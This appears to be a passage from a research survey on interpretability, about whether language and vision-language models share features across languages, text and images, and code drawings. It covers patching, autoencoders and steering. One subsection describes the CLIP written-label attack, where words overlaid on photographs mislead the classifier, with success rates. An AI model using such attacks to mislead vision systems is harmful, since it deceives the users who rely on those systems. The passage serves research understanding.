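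The shared space is probably common to many languages but skewed towards those with the most training text. Most of this evidence concerns how close the space is to English words, not whether it uses English categories. Spanish verbs such as *jugar* and *tocar*, which divide the meanings of English "play", would test the categories directly. It is sensible for an intervention test to include at least one setting with no English in the prompt or the expected output, as Nguyen and colleagues did.

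### When the model settles on an output language

Activation patching, which doesn't require an autoencoder, can show when a model determines the content of its output and when it determines the language. Researchers copy the internal state at one layer and token from one run of the model into another, then check which properties of the first run appear in the second run's output.

Qian and Scherrer used sentences that a model translated well in one language direction and badly in another. They copied the state at the last token of the prompt from the good run into the bad one, then repeated this with a state from a good run on a different sentence. The state carries something general, such as the output language, if both copies work equally well, and the sentence's content if only the copy from the matching sentence works.

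In Gemma 3 4B, copying the state at layers 15 to 16 (out of 34) from a translation into English switched most outputs to English. The state from an unrelated sentence did this just as well, so the signal that switched the language contained no detectable content. Content became transferable at layer 17. The clearest evidence came from a multiple-choice reading test, on questions the model answered correctly in one language but not another. Copying the state from the correct run gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Copying the state from a different question gave 26%, about chance.

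Most target languages other than English became transferable only at layers 22 to 24, and the patch often failed to switch the output to them. It did so for 44% of sentences when the choice was between Khmer and Chinese, but only 12% for Norwegian and Swedish. In both Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, a signal for English came first, then content one layer later, and finally the specific target language. This agrees with English being the default in Haiku.

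In the same study, patching the whole state moved 76–97% of outputs into English, but changing three to seven hand-checked language features left the figure at 0–5%, the same as with no intervention. Even the 50 most relevant features in the dictionary accounted for only about half of the direction that caused the switch. A feature intervention may therefore fail because the dictionary missed the mechanism, rather than because the languages don't share one. Language features did change the output in Haiku, so the outcome may depend on the dictionary and on where in the model researchers intervene.

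Sonkin and Baeumel separated a third decision, word order. Their model was translating "the green car" into French, where the noun comes first, so the next word was *voiture* ("car"). They copied in the state from a run translating "the red chair" into Dutch, where the adjective comes first. In Llama 3 8B, copying early layers changed nothing. From layer 14, the next word became *verte*, French for "green", so the model had taken on the Dutch word order while still producing French. From layer 17 it was *groene*, Dutch for "green", and from layer 19 it was *rode*, Dutch for "red".

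Word order changed first, then language, then content, in eight of nine combinations of model and sentence type. In the ninth, word order and language changed together. The effect of word order alone was generally modest, and it was negligible in mGPT. In Llama 3 and Aya, the researchers traced this effect partly to individual attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer. These heads raised the probability of the new word order without favouring the new language.

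The two studies seem to disagree about whether a model determines the content or the output language first, possibly because their tests differ. Qian and Scherrer copied a state with the same content as the run that received it, so the copy only had to help the model produce that content. Sonkin and Baeumel copied a state with different content, which had to override a source sentence still available to the model. A claim that a model determines its output language at a particular layer therefore applies only to the test that produced it.

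### Shared grammar

Grammar is a useful case because languages differ in how they mark a distinction and in whether they mark it at all. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a mechanism found in one language also works in another. It covers 15 languages, four models and three constructions: verbs that agree with their subject in number, pronouns that agree in gender, and questions such as "I know what she saw".

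For number agreement, they took pairs such as "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are". They trained a single direction $a$, of length 1, so that replacing only the part of the activation along that direction would change the verb. If $b$ is the activation for "the man" and $s$ the one for "the men", the new activation is

$$b' = b + (s \cdot a - b \cdot a)\,a.$$

The part of $b$ at right angles to $a$ stays the same. The researchers then applied the English direction, without retraining it, to Italian sentences about *l'uomo* and *gli uomini* to see whether *è* ("is") would change to *sono* ("are").

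Directions transferred between languages in all three constructions and all four models, significantly better than in two control conditions. One control replaced the correct endings with unrelated words such as "dog" and "run", and the other used a direction trained on a different construction. Transfer for number agreement and the questions largely survived when the researchers tested different words from those used in training, which suggests that these directions do more than link translations of particular words.

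At every sentence position tested, a direction transferred less well between two languages the more their grammars differed. Whether the languages belonged to the same family explained less of the variation in transfer. In mGPT, the one model whose training data is public, the languages that shared most with others were those whose grammar was most typical of the sample. The amount of training text clearly mattered only for gender agreement. These mGPT comparisons involve at most 13 languages, so they are suggestive at best. If an English direction fails in Japanese, the cause could be the distance between the two grammars, so researchers should also test languages whose grammars fall between them.

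In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) studied agreement in 29 languages. They patched one attention head at a time to find which heads helped a model choose the verb form that fits "I", "she" or "they". Verbs change with the subject in this way in 24 of the languages, but not in four others, including Chinese and Swedish. When verbs change in both languages of a pair, the model relied on much more similar sets of heads than when they change in only one. The heads shared by two languages whose verbs change also divided their attention between the pronoun, the verb and the rest of the prompt in very similar ways.

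English verbs change only in the third person singular, as in "she speaks". When the prompt required that form, the important heads in English were more like those in languages such as Spanish than when it required a form such as "I speak" or "you speak". The sharing depended on whether the sentence required agreement as well as on its language.

This study compares the locations and attention patterns of heads, so it does not show that a signal from a Spanish sentence would work in a Russian one. The experiments by Boguraev and colleagues come closer. The prompts were also conjugation exercises that named a verb and a pronoun and asked for the matching form, and the researchers kept only those that the models completed correctly. But the English result affects how to interpret a failed transfer. If a feature for plural subjects changes the verb in Spanish but not in Chinese, it may still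 represent the same thing in both languages, because Chinese verbs have no plural form. Before the test, researchers need to check that each language has a form the feature could change.

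## Comparing text with images and with drawings written as code

A sentence and its translation can share cues such as names and numerals, but a photograph of a volcano has none of these. The model receives the photograph as a few hundred visual tokens, without spelling or grammar. If a feature fires on "volcano", on 火山 and on the photograph, a cue shared by the two texts can't explain all three.

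Images raise two further problems. First, models learn to process images largely from pictures paired with captions, or with questions and answers about them. A model that has seen thousands of volcano photographs captioned "volcano" may have learned the picture as one more trigger for the word, which would fit the list explanation. Second, pictures can contain writing. If half the test photographs are postcards with "Etna" printed on them, a feature that responds to the written name would seem to recognise the mountain.

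Researchers can separate the effect of writing in an image from the effect of what the image depicts by varying the two independently. They need a volcano without writing, a volcano behind a bakery sign, and a bakery with "VOLCANO" painted over the door. The effect of captions is harder to separate because the model learned to process images partly from captions. The best remedy is to use pictures that people would rarely caption with the concept's name, such as a street of cars covered in grey ash.

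### CLIP's neurons and the written-label attack

The best-known early result of this kind comes from CLIP, which OpenAI announced in early 2021. CLIP has an image network and a text network, neither of which writes text. OpenAI trained them together on images and captions from the internet so that each image and its caption receive similar vectors.

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied single neurons near the end of CLIP's image network. One responds to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to comic-book drawings of the character, and to images of the word "spider". In an older image classifier, a neuron that detects people responded to photographs of faces, but not significantly to drawings or text. They compared the CLIP neurons to the concept cells that respond to Halle Berry's face and name.

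"Text" here means writing inside an image, which CLIP's image network receives as pixels. The neurons therefore connect the appearance of a thing with the appearance of its written name, and are not evidence about text tokens. A neuron for positive messages responded to "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", but the researchers found no case in which the network linked a word in a non-Latin script to its meaning. It could recognise a script as Chinese or Arabic and activate neurons for the region. A neuron that responds to both photographs of a thing and its English name may therefore not respond to its name in other languages.

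Another neuron responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Goh and colleagues call such neurons "conjoined" because their concepts overlap superficially in one form, here the spelling, but otherwise concern different subjects. They hadn't ruled out coincidence, but if this explanation is right, a neuron can respond to both a city's name and pictures of the city while its responses are linked by a string of letters, much like those of the "coff" feature in Llama.

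The researchers then used the neurons' response to writing to mislead the model. They overlaid a word eight times on each of 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, changing 7–8% of the pixels. Without the writing, a simple classifier built on CLIP's image network labelled 74.2% of the photographs correctly.

| Writing added | Label the attack aimed for | Photographs that received it |
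|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% |

The last attack works because a neuron responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs. According to OpenAI, photographs of handwritten labels could often fool the model too, so the attack needs only pen and paper.

In these errors, the classifier had to assign one label to an image that contained, say, a dog and the word "trash", and it assigned the label that matched the writing. CLIP may still have detected the dog, but the errors show that writing could dominate its response to a picture. This matters for testing invariance, because a researcher who tested the piggy-bank neuron only on advertisements for savings accounts would not know whether it was responding to the piggy banks or to the prices.

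The attack rates in the table apply only to CLIP, which much stronger models have since replaced for understanding images. However, many later language models use vision encoders trained in the same way as CLIP, and a more recent model shows a link between writing and concepts. Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, generated images to match the activations that single words produce in Gemma 3 4B. From the first layer on, many of the images contained writing that described the concept instead of a picture of it. This result doesn't show that a written label would override a photograph in Gemma 3, but it is a good reason to keep writing out of the test images.

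### How image tokens come to activate text features

In a language model that accepts images, a feature can respond to a picture only after the picture's tokens have taken a form the feature can detect. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) looked for the layer where this happens. They connected one of CLIP's image networks to Gemma 2 2B through an adapter, a single linear layer, and trained only the adapter while keeping both networks frozen. Because Gemma had learned from text alone, any feature that a picture activated was one it had already developed for text.

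The resulting model scored 73% on a test of whether a named object is present in a picture, compared with 69% for the first version of LLaVA, an open model whose language part did train on images.

The researchers ran 5,000 images through the model and applied public autoencoders, trained on text, to the visual tokens at every layer. They first measured the reconstruction error, averaged over the visual tokens at each layer. An autoencoder can only add up directions it learned from text, so it reconstructs an activation badly if much of that activation lies along other directions.

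The second measure was sparsity, the average share of the dictionary's features that are active on a visual token. Text activates few features per token. If a picture activates far more, the autoencoder is probably approximating an unfamiliar vector by combining roughly similar directions. A low reconstruction error is therefore meaningful only if the number of active features is also low.

As a baseline, the researchers gave the model text containing the same information as the picture and calculated both measures for it. The baseline is especially important for the error, which they did not divide by the size of the activations. The error could therefore change from one layer to the next because the activations grow or shrink, and comparing it with the error for text at the same layer guards against misreading such a change.

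Neither measure shows whether the active features relate to the image. For each of 1,000 images, Venhoff and colleagues therefore took the three features that fired most strongly on the visual tokens and asked GPT-4o whether any of their labels strongly matched something in the image. They first excluded features that fired on more than 5% of the images or on more than 0.5% of the text used to label them.

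All three measures converged at around layer 18 of 26. Reconstruction error and the number of active features fell, and the rate of matching labels rose steeply. The labels have the usual weaknesses of automatic labels, and a useful baseline would have been how often the top three labels match a different, randomly chosen image. Even so, the agreement between the measures is good evidence that by layer 18 the model represents pictures largely with features it learned from text.

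This is a striking result for invariance because the language model never trained on pictures, but the caption problem remains. Training adjusted the adapter until the frozen model produced the right captions and answers, and CLIP also trained on captions. The adapter may have learned which inputs make the model write "volcano", and the volcano feature would then activate as a step in producing that word.

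In LLaVA models, whose language part is trained on images, text and images also share more features in later layers. Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, trained autoencoders on a mixture of text and visual tokens at five layers of LLaVA-NeXT 7B. Human raters described each feature's text examples and image examples separately, then judged whether the two descriptions matched. Text and images mostly had separate features, but the share of features with matching descriptions rose in later layers. Some of the separation may come from the autoencoder, which can learn separate features for text and images even where the model's representations of them overlap. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) reports that building structure into the visual side of an autoencoder makes its features more consistent across text and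 images.

A second LLaVA study seems to have found much more sharing, but it compared text about a concept with text about a picture. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) asked LLaVA 1.5 to define a concept, with a question such as "What is a clock?", and recorded the most active features. Then they showed it a picture of a clock, asked for a description, and read the features from the description it wrote. For nearly every concept they examined, many of the same features were active in both cases. The overlap shows that LLaVA recognised the clock. To find out whether a picture activates a text feature, researchers have to read the feature on the visual tokens, or at least before the model has written anything.

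### Why Gemma 3 seems to align text and images much earlier

Wybitul and colleagues reached a very different conclusion about where in a model text and images share representations. At each of seven layers of Gemma 3 4B, they took the activation for a word such as "Jupiter" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other words to get a direction for what is distinctive about Jupiter. They then started from a plain grey image and adjusted its pixels step by step until the activations of its visual tokens, minus those for plain grey, pointed as closely as possible in that direction. They then asked GPT-5 what the image showed.

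At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the images for animals, and about 70% of those for seasons, 50% for activities and 30% for celebrations. If the model being studied represented Jupiter in text and in pictures along unrelated directions, the images should look like noise to another model. GPT-5 almost never recognised images for famous people or nationalities at any layer. Recognition dropped sharply for nearly all categories at layers 15 and 20, and recovered only partly at layers 25 and 30. A different model, InternVL 3 8B, showed no such drop for animals, the only category tested.

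Those percentages are inflated for some categories because GPT-5 received a hint about the category. If the hint is that a picture shows a season, a random guess will be right a quarter of the time. Without hints, only animals were reliably recognisable. Some images also contained words, which GPT-5 can read. The researchers did not count these images, so we don't know how often GPT-5 identified winter just by reading the word "winter".

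A separate check compared the activations for the words "apple" and "orange" with those for 100 real photographs of each fruit. In layers 1 to 15 and 22 to 34, each word was closer to photographs of its own fruit than to those of the other. In the layers between, both words were closer to white noise than to any photograph of fruit. Two fruits are a very small sample, but the early alignment in this check does not depend on hints or artificial images.

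A third method, applied to the same model, supports the later estimate. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained a transcoder for each MLP in Gemma 3 4B and inspected the features that contributed to the model's answers about pictures. Features that represented both a thing's appearance and its meaning appeared only from about layer 20.

| Study | Language model | Evidence of alignment | Where it appears |
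|---|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, never trained on images | A few text features can rebuild the visual tokens, and their labels fit the picture | Around layer 18 of 26 |
| Rajaram and colleagues | LLaVA-NeXT 7B | Raters describe a feature's texts and images in the same way | Increasingly from layer 8 to layer 24 |
| Wybitul and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | An image fitted to a word's activation is recognisable | Layer 1, with a gap in the middle |
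| Yang and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | A feature covers both appearance and meaning | From about layer 20 of 34 |

One difference is training. Gemma 3's language part learned from visual tokens and text together, so its early layers could adapt to pictures, while the frozen Gemma 2's could not. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the last two rows of the table are for the same model.

The rest of the explanation probably lies in what the methods count as alignment. Suppose that every visual token has a component of 10 along a direction common to all images, and that a photograph of an apple adds 1 along an apple direction. Every text token has a component of 10 along a different direction, common to all text, and the word "apple" adds 1 along the same apple direction. If the three directions are at right angles, the cosine similarity of the two activations is

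$$\frac{10 \cdot 0 + 0 \cdot 10 + 1 \cdot 1}{\sqrt{101}\,\sqrt{101}} \approx 0.01,$$

so they look unrelated. Subtract the component common to each kind of input, as Wybitul and colleagues do, and only the apple direction is left on both sides, for a similarity of 1. An autoencoder trained on text would meanwhile have no direction for the component common to images. It would miss 100 of the activation's squared length of 101, and the reconstruction error would suggest that the photograph had not been translated into text features at all.

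Both descriptions of this invented case are correct, because the concept is aligned from the start but most of the activation isn't. Large components common to all images might also activate irrelevant features strongly enough to push "apple" out of the top three, which would delay the match between labels and pictures. Transcoders could also miss early alignment because they describe what each MLP computes, and an apple direction that enters the residual stream directly from the vision encoder doesn't need an MLP to compute it.

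Wybitul and colleagues point out that their search might fail to generate a recognisable image even if one exists, so their result sets only a lower limit on alignment. Conversely, finding an image that matches a word at layer 1 doesn't mean that ordinary photographs match it well. Running all the measures on one set of photographs in one model would settle much of this. Until then, researchers who claim that text and images align at a certain layer need to specify whether they mean whole activations, features or differences between concepts.

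If a feature in an early layer fires on a word but not on a picture of the same thing, the cause may be components unrelated to the feature's concept. Testing the same concept in the middle and later layers is fairer, provided the model still uses the visual tokens there.

### Whether the model uses what text and images share

That last condition may not hold in LLaVA-NeXT. Rajaram and colleagues computed steering directions from pictures by subtracting the average activation for one kind of object from the average for another. Adding a direction to the visual tokens of a different picture changed how the model described it. When they steered a photograph of hay bales towards pizza, the model described a picnic, keeping the outdoor setting. Directions computed from words worked no better than random ones.

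The researchers' explanation is that visual tokens resemble text mainly in later layers, after the model has copied what it needs from them to the text tokens. Setting every visual token to zero in early layers ruined the model's descriptions, but doing so after layer 12 had a negligible effect. This test measured how coherent the descriptions were, so a fluent description of the wrong object would pass. But steering with picture-based directions also became weaker with depth, which points to the same explanation. A text feature that fires on visual tokens in a late layer may therefore have no effect on the answer.

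Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, found further evidence that the timing matters. They gave three models five tasks in matching text and image versions, such as counting the bananas in a list of words or in a picture. For each version, they searched for a circuit, the smallest set of attention heads and neurons that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance when the researchers replaced all other components' activations with those from a different prompt.

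The text and image circuits shared only 18% of their components on average, after correcting for the overlap between random sets of the same size. Overlap was close to zero for the components that process the list or the picture, 12% for those that process the question, and 38% for those that produce the answer.

Yet the researchers could swap the question parts of the text and image circuits with little loss of performance, and the same was true of the answer parts. Swapping the parts that process the list or the picture greatly reduced performance. So components that differ almost completely can perform the same function, just as one shared feature can have different effects in different languages.

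All three models were generally more accurate on text than on pictures. Nikankin and colleagues copied the activations of visual tokens from later layers, where they are more like those of text, back into earlier layers. This closed about a third of the accuracy gap on average, without any training. Text-like representations of pictures therefore seem to help the model if they are present in early enough layers.

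Yang and colleagues ran a swap similar to the antonym experiments in Haiku. They showed Gemma 3 a picture of Mars with the unfinished sentence "This is the planet", suppressed the middle-layer features for Mars's appearance, and activated those they had found for a picture of Earth. Features in later layers and the model's answer both changed to Earth. The sentence stayed the same, so the change in the answer must have come from features of the picture. But they ran the experiment in a version of the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs, whereas the Haiku swaps used the original model. They also judged the results by eye and did not measure a success rate.

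Their other cases show how a feature's response to a picture can mislead. A picture of a six-fingered hand activated features for the number five, and the model answered "five". The features seem to have responded to the hand, which usually has five fingers, rather than to the number of fingers shown. A picture of Mars activated features for space shuttles, although none was visible. Researchers who used these pictures to confirm the labels "five" and "space shuttle" would have wrongly concluded that the features recognized something in the picture, when they were responding to an association.

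The clearest example of the caption problem is a picture of a sea otter. One of the features it activated also responded to pictures of sea urchins, sea slugs and sea cucumbers, which look nothing like an otter but also have "sea" in their English names. The feature may help the model write that word, which is the first token of "sea otter". Or it may represent life in the sea, with the shared word being incidental. Pictures of an octopus and a dolphin would help distinguish these explanations, since neither animal has "sea" in its name. If the feature stays inactive on them, it groups pictures by an English word, and its response to both pictures and text would not be evidence that it represents a kind of animal.

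### Faces and animals drawn in code

Drawings written as text allow a different comparison, without a vision encoder. ASCII art builds a picture from keyboard characters, for example with two @ signs as eyes. SVG is a drawing format in which each line of code names a shape and gives its position, size and colour. A model receives either as ordinary text tokens. Only the arrangement of the characters or shapes makes some of them eyes, since a black circle in an SVG file could equally be a wheel or a full stop.

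In October 2025, Anthropic published a short study of ASCII and SVG drawings, which it asked readers to treat like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. The researchers used Claude to generate smiley faces in both formats and removed all comments and descriptions from the code. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one feature fired on the eyes of both the ASCII and SVG faces and on prose about eyes in several languages. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 had features for eyes, mouths and noses that fired on the ASCII face and on an SVG drawing of a dog. Similar features fired on a dog that a person had drawn.

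A list of words can't explain this, because the drawings contain no word for "eye". Shared characters can't either, since an @ sign and a line of code defining a circle have almost nothing in common. The feature might still be a more complicated list, with entries such as "small dark circle after a large yellow one". The internet contains many SVG files with labelled eyes, so a model could learn such an entry much as it learns from captions.

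The context tests show that the feature doesn't respond to the shapes by themselves. An @ sign does not activate it alone but does after the top of a head, which can be just an underscore and a pair of slashes. In SVG, a circle for the face has to come first. Anthropic describes the response as sensitive to the length of each ASCII line, the colour of the circles and the dimensions of the drawing, but also as quite resilient to changes in colour or radius. It gives no figures for the size of either effect.

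The steering experiments are the best evidence that some of these features have the same meaning in prose and in drawings. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 the code for a smiley face and asked for a similar one. They had chosen the features to change by running ordinary sentences about smiles, eyes or cats through the model. One of these features, "say smile", fires on tokens that typically come before the word "smile" and also fires just before the mouth in the ASCII face.

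Steering this feature negatively produced a frowning face in both SVG and ASCII. At about half that strength, the mouth was a straight line. Steering a "say cat" feature positively added ears, whiskers and a muzzle in the style of the original drawing.

The SVG code shows why a feature for the word "smile" alone would not be enough. The mouth in the prompt is a curve from (30, 60) to (70, 60), bent towards (50, 80). SVG measures height downwards from the top, so the middle of the curve is lower than its ends and the face smiles. Changing the 80 to 60 would make the mouth straight, and changing it to 40 would make a frown. To change the expression this way, the model has to write a different number, in code where the word "smile" never appears. The "coff" feature could change only words with the same letters, whereas this feature changes what a smile looks like, which is much closer to a consequence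 of the concept.

The frown is weaker evidence than the cat because, as with the code error feature, it came from a negative strength, which never occurs in ordinary use. Features like "say smile", which promote a word, worked better for steering than features that respond to a concept in the input, so the feature that recognises eyes in a drawing may not be the one that helps to draw them.

### Does dependence on order count against an abstract concept?

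Several of Anthropic's tests changed the order of the lines in a drawing, and the features often stopped firing or fired on the wrong shape. Some of these changes also altered the picture, so the results don't necessarily all show a failure of invariance. They do where the picture stayed the same, because the order in which somebody draws a dog doesn't affect what the dog looks like.

| Change to the drawing | Response | Is it still the same picture? |
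|---|---|---|
| Smiley's eyes moved before the rest of the face | The eyes feature stops firing | No. In ASCII the eyes are now above the head, and in SVG the filled face covers them |
| One part of the dog's eyes moved to the top of the SVG code | The eyes feature weakens on that part and still fires on the others | Possibly not, since later shapes may cover it |
| Nose of the human-drawn dog moved from before the eyes to after them | Nose features, inactive before, now fire | Yes, unless the nose and eyes overlap |
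| Dog's mouth and tail moved away from the eyes in the code | The mouth feature fires most on the red collar | The collar itself has not changed |

SVG paints shapes in the order they are written, so a later shape hides an earlier one beneath it. Moving the code for a smiley's eyes before the code for its yellow face therefore hides the eyes, and a feature for visible eyes should stop firing.

Reading order explains the result for the nose. A language model reads code from beginning to end, and the activations at each token can depend only on that token and earlier ones. When the model reaches the circle that represents the nose, it has not yet read the code for the eyes, so it may be unable to distinguish the nose from a button or a ball. Gemma 3 doesn't have this difficulty with photographs, because its visual tokens can attend to one another in both directions.

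Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small black circle near the start of an SVG file is a nose 2% of the time, and that the same circle after a pair of eyes is a nose 50% of the time. A feature that tracked how likely the shape is to be a nose would barely fire in the first case and fire strongly in the second. A person reading the code one line at a time would make the same guesses. We should expect any system that infers a concept from partial evidence to depend on order, so this dependence alone isn't evidence against an abstract concept.

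The collar is harder to interpret. It is a rounded red rectangle that comes after a pair of eyes, so the model could reasonably take it for a mouth. But the feature kept firing throughout the collar's definition and into that of the bell hanging from it. Perhaps the model has learned that the mouth usually comes soon after the eyes in drawings of faces, and uses that order as a cue when reading whatever comes next. Anthropic leaves open whether the cause is the collar's shape or its closeness to the eyes, in the code or in the picture.

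The tail gives some evidence that the model doesn't rely only on order. In the original drawing, the mouth feature began to fire on the curve for the tail, which uses the same kind of SVG element as the mouth, but it stopped as soon as the coordinates began. The model seems to have used the coordinates to tell that the tail wasn't a mouth. But the eyes feature also fired to some extent on the dog's ears and nose, so it may fire on many shapes once the model has started to treat a drawing as an animal.

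Further drawings could distinguish inference from a rule about order. One test would keep the collar in its place in the code but change its coordinates, so that it sits above the eyes or far from the head. This should weaken a feature that depends on inferring a mouth from the evidence, but not one that follows the order of the lines. Another test would leave the nose before the eyes but begin the file with a comment saying that the drawing is of a dog and starts with its nose. Inference should work equally well with evidence in words. A circle with two dots that is plainly a button or a bowling ball would be the negative control that the published tests lack.

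Researchers could also ask the model what the first circle represents after the last line of the drawing, when it has all the evidence, and measure the feature then. If the nose feature fires at that point, the model has revised its interpretation, and the feature was inactive earlier only because the model had not yet read the later lines. If the feature stays inactive and the model calls the circle a button, the concept does depend on the order of the code.

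## How the choice of autoencoder creates or hides a shared feature

Suppose one feature fires on captions about baseball and a different one fires on photographs of it. The model may represent the sport in two separate ways, or the autoencoder may have split a single representation. Such a split can happen because training rewards accurate reconstruction from few features, regardless of which inputs mean the same thing. An autoencoder can also combine two unrelated directions into one feature.

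Most of the evidence comes from models like CLIP, which turn each image or caption into a single vector, called an embedding. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues trained autoencoders on four vision-language models, including CLIP, and calculated what share of each feature's activation came from images (*Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, 2025). For most features the share was near 0 or near 1, and these single-modality features accounted for almost all of the total activation. This is the modality split, in which one concept activates different features depending on whether it appears as text or as an image. The split is surprising because these models are meant to match images with text.

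### Why accurate reconstruction can split a concept

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, propose that these models represent the same concept along somewhat different directions in images and in text. In their account, concept $i$ has the direction $\phi_i$ in images and $\psi_i$ in text, both of length 1. A photograph and a caption that contain the same concepts, with strengths $z_i$, have the embeddings

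$$x = \sum_i z_i \phi_i, \qquad y = \sum_i z_i \psi_i.$$

An autoencoder with enough features reconstructs these embeddings best when every direction has its own feature, since one feature can't point in two directions. Each concept then has one feature for images and another for text, so $n$ concepts use $2n$ features. Lee and colleagues prove that if the dictionary has $m \geq 2n$ features and each concept is rare, the error is lowest when the dictionary contains all the directions $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n$ and $\psi_1, \dots, \psi_n$.

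With fewer features, some directions have to share one. The error is then lowest when directions that lie close together share a feature, even if they belong to different concepts. Formally, if $m < 2n$, the best dictionary sorts the $2n$ directions into $m$ groups $A_1, \dots, A_m$ so as to maximise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} \lambda_{\max}\Big(\sum_{i \in A_j} \mu_i\, \theta_i \theta_i^\top\Big),$$

where $\theta_i$ is any of the $2n$ directions and $\mu_i$ is its average squared strength when active. The largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, measures how much of a group's squared length a single direction can capture.

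To see how far apart real directions are, the researchers trained one autoencoder on photographs and another on their captions, then looked for pairs of features that fired together. In CLIP, an image feature and a caption feature for baseball had a correlation of 0.67. Their cosine distance was 0.42, which means a cosine of 0.58, or an angle of about 55 degrees. The best single feature for both would point midway between them and keep

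$$\frac{1 + 0.58}{2} = 0.79$$

of each direction's squared length. It would lose the other 21%, whereas two separate features would lose nothing.

A second, invented concept helps illustrate the merging result. Suppose that cricket's photograph and caption directions also have a cosine of 0.58, and that the directions for the two sports have a cosine of 0.8 within each modality. At equal strengths, merging two directions adds a total squared error of 1 minus their cosine. Merging baseball's photograph and caption directions adds 0.42, while merging the caption directions of baseball and cricket adds only 0.20. If the dictionary had two features, one would cover both sports in captions and the other would cover both in photographs, assuming that the cosine between a photograph of one sport and a caption about the other is below 0.58. Even though this dictionary has exactly one feature per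 concept, it would split both concepts by modality and fail to distinguish the two sports.

Across four models, pairs of features that fired together more reliably also had more similar directions, but the distance between directions was still well above zero even for pairs with a correlation of 0.8 or more. Some of that distance may be noise, because two autoencoders trained on the same data also learn somewhat different directions. The distance between matching features in two image autoencoders would be a useful baseline. Features can also correlate without representing the same concept. For example, a feature for photographs of baseball diamonds would correlate with one for the word "bat".

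### How far this carries over to language models

The proofs assume that concepts occur independently and that the autoencoder keeps only its strongest feature, has no bias terms, and uses the same weights to encode and decode. The experiments used ordinary Top-k autoencoders, but only on embeddings from CLIP-type models. In a language model, many features are active on each token, and nobody knows how many concepts the model represents, so we can't say whether a dictionary of 65,536 features is above or below $2n$.

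A dictionary can merge distinct directions even when it has more features than the data has directions. On artificial data with 3,072 directions, a dictionary of 8,192 features still merged image and text directions that were close but not identical. Dead features may be the reason, because they leave fewer usable features.

The general logic that carries over is that separate features reconstruct two different directions better whenever there is room for both. A count from a language model is at least consistent with this. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (Lanza, Lee and Wermter, 2026) used another model to describe the images and the texts that most strongly activated each of 5,000 features in LLaVA-NeXT 8B. It classified 2,291 features as textual, 470 as visual and only 132 as multimodal, meaning that the two descriptions had a similarity above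 0.8. A cutoff of 0.7 would have given 223 multimodal features, and 0.9 would have given 23.

Definitions also explain much of an apparent contradiction. *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of CLIP's features are cross-modal. It counts a feature as cross-modal if the image share of its activation is within one standard deviation of the average for all features. In any bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of features meet that condition, whatever the average is.

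### A split without different directions

An autoencoder can split a concept into separate features even if the model gives it a single direction. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that many features fired only on images or only on text, although their directions barely distinguished the two. They attribute this to the step in the autoencoder that decides which features are active.

Suppose a Top-k autoencoder keeps two features per input, and its volcano feature scores 4 on both a caption and a photograph. On the caption, the two highest other features score 5 and 3, so the autoencoder keeps the volcano feature. On the photograph, features common to many images score 9 and 7, so the autoencoder sets the volcano feature to zero. The volcano feature then looks like a text feature, though the model represented the volcano equally strongly both times.

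*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes an autoencoder based on matching pursuit, a method that picks one feature at a time and subtracts what that feature explains before picking the next. Content specific to images or text tends to be picked and subtracted first, so it interferes less with the choice of shared concepts. This autoencoder learned features that responded to both images and text where standard autoencoders had split them by modality.

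This design only partly solves the problem. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, tested it on artificial data in which shared concepts had identical directions in both modalities. The autoencoder identified which concepts were active with an accuracy of only 0.29. Accuracy rose to 0.52 when they added a small reward for using the same features on both halves of a pair.

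### What the remedies cost

That reward, the Iso-Energy penalty, is one of two ways to force features to align during training. *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders* (Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli, 2026) uses the other, a group-sparse penalty. For a feature with strength $z_i$ on the image and $w_i$ on the caption, this penalty adds $\sqrt{z_i^2 + w_i^2}$ to the loss. Two separate features, one active at strength 1 only on the image and the other at strength 1 only on the caption, therefore add 2, while one shared feature at strength 1 on both adds about 1.41.

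Lee and colleagues prefer to train a separate autoencoder for each modality, then match the features by choosing the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. They compared the approaches on CLIP, using the same total number of parameters for each. The last two columns show how well the features alone can be used to pick the right caption for a photograph and to label photographs from ImageNet.

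| Method | Reconstruction error | Right caption ranked first | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared autoencoder | 0.090 | 6.1% | 15.7% |
| Shared, with Iso-Energy penalty | 0.091 | 4.7% | 13.0% |
| Shared, with group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 26.6% |
| Separate, not matched | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Separate, matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 25.1% |

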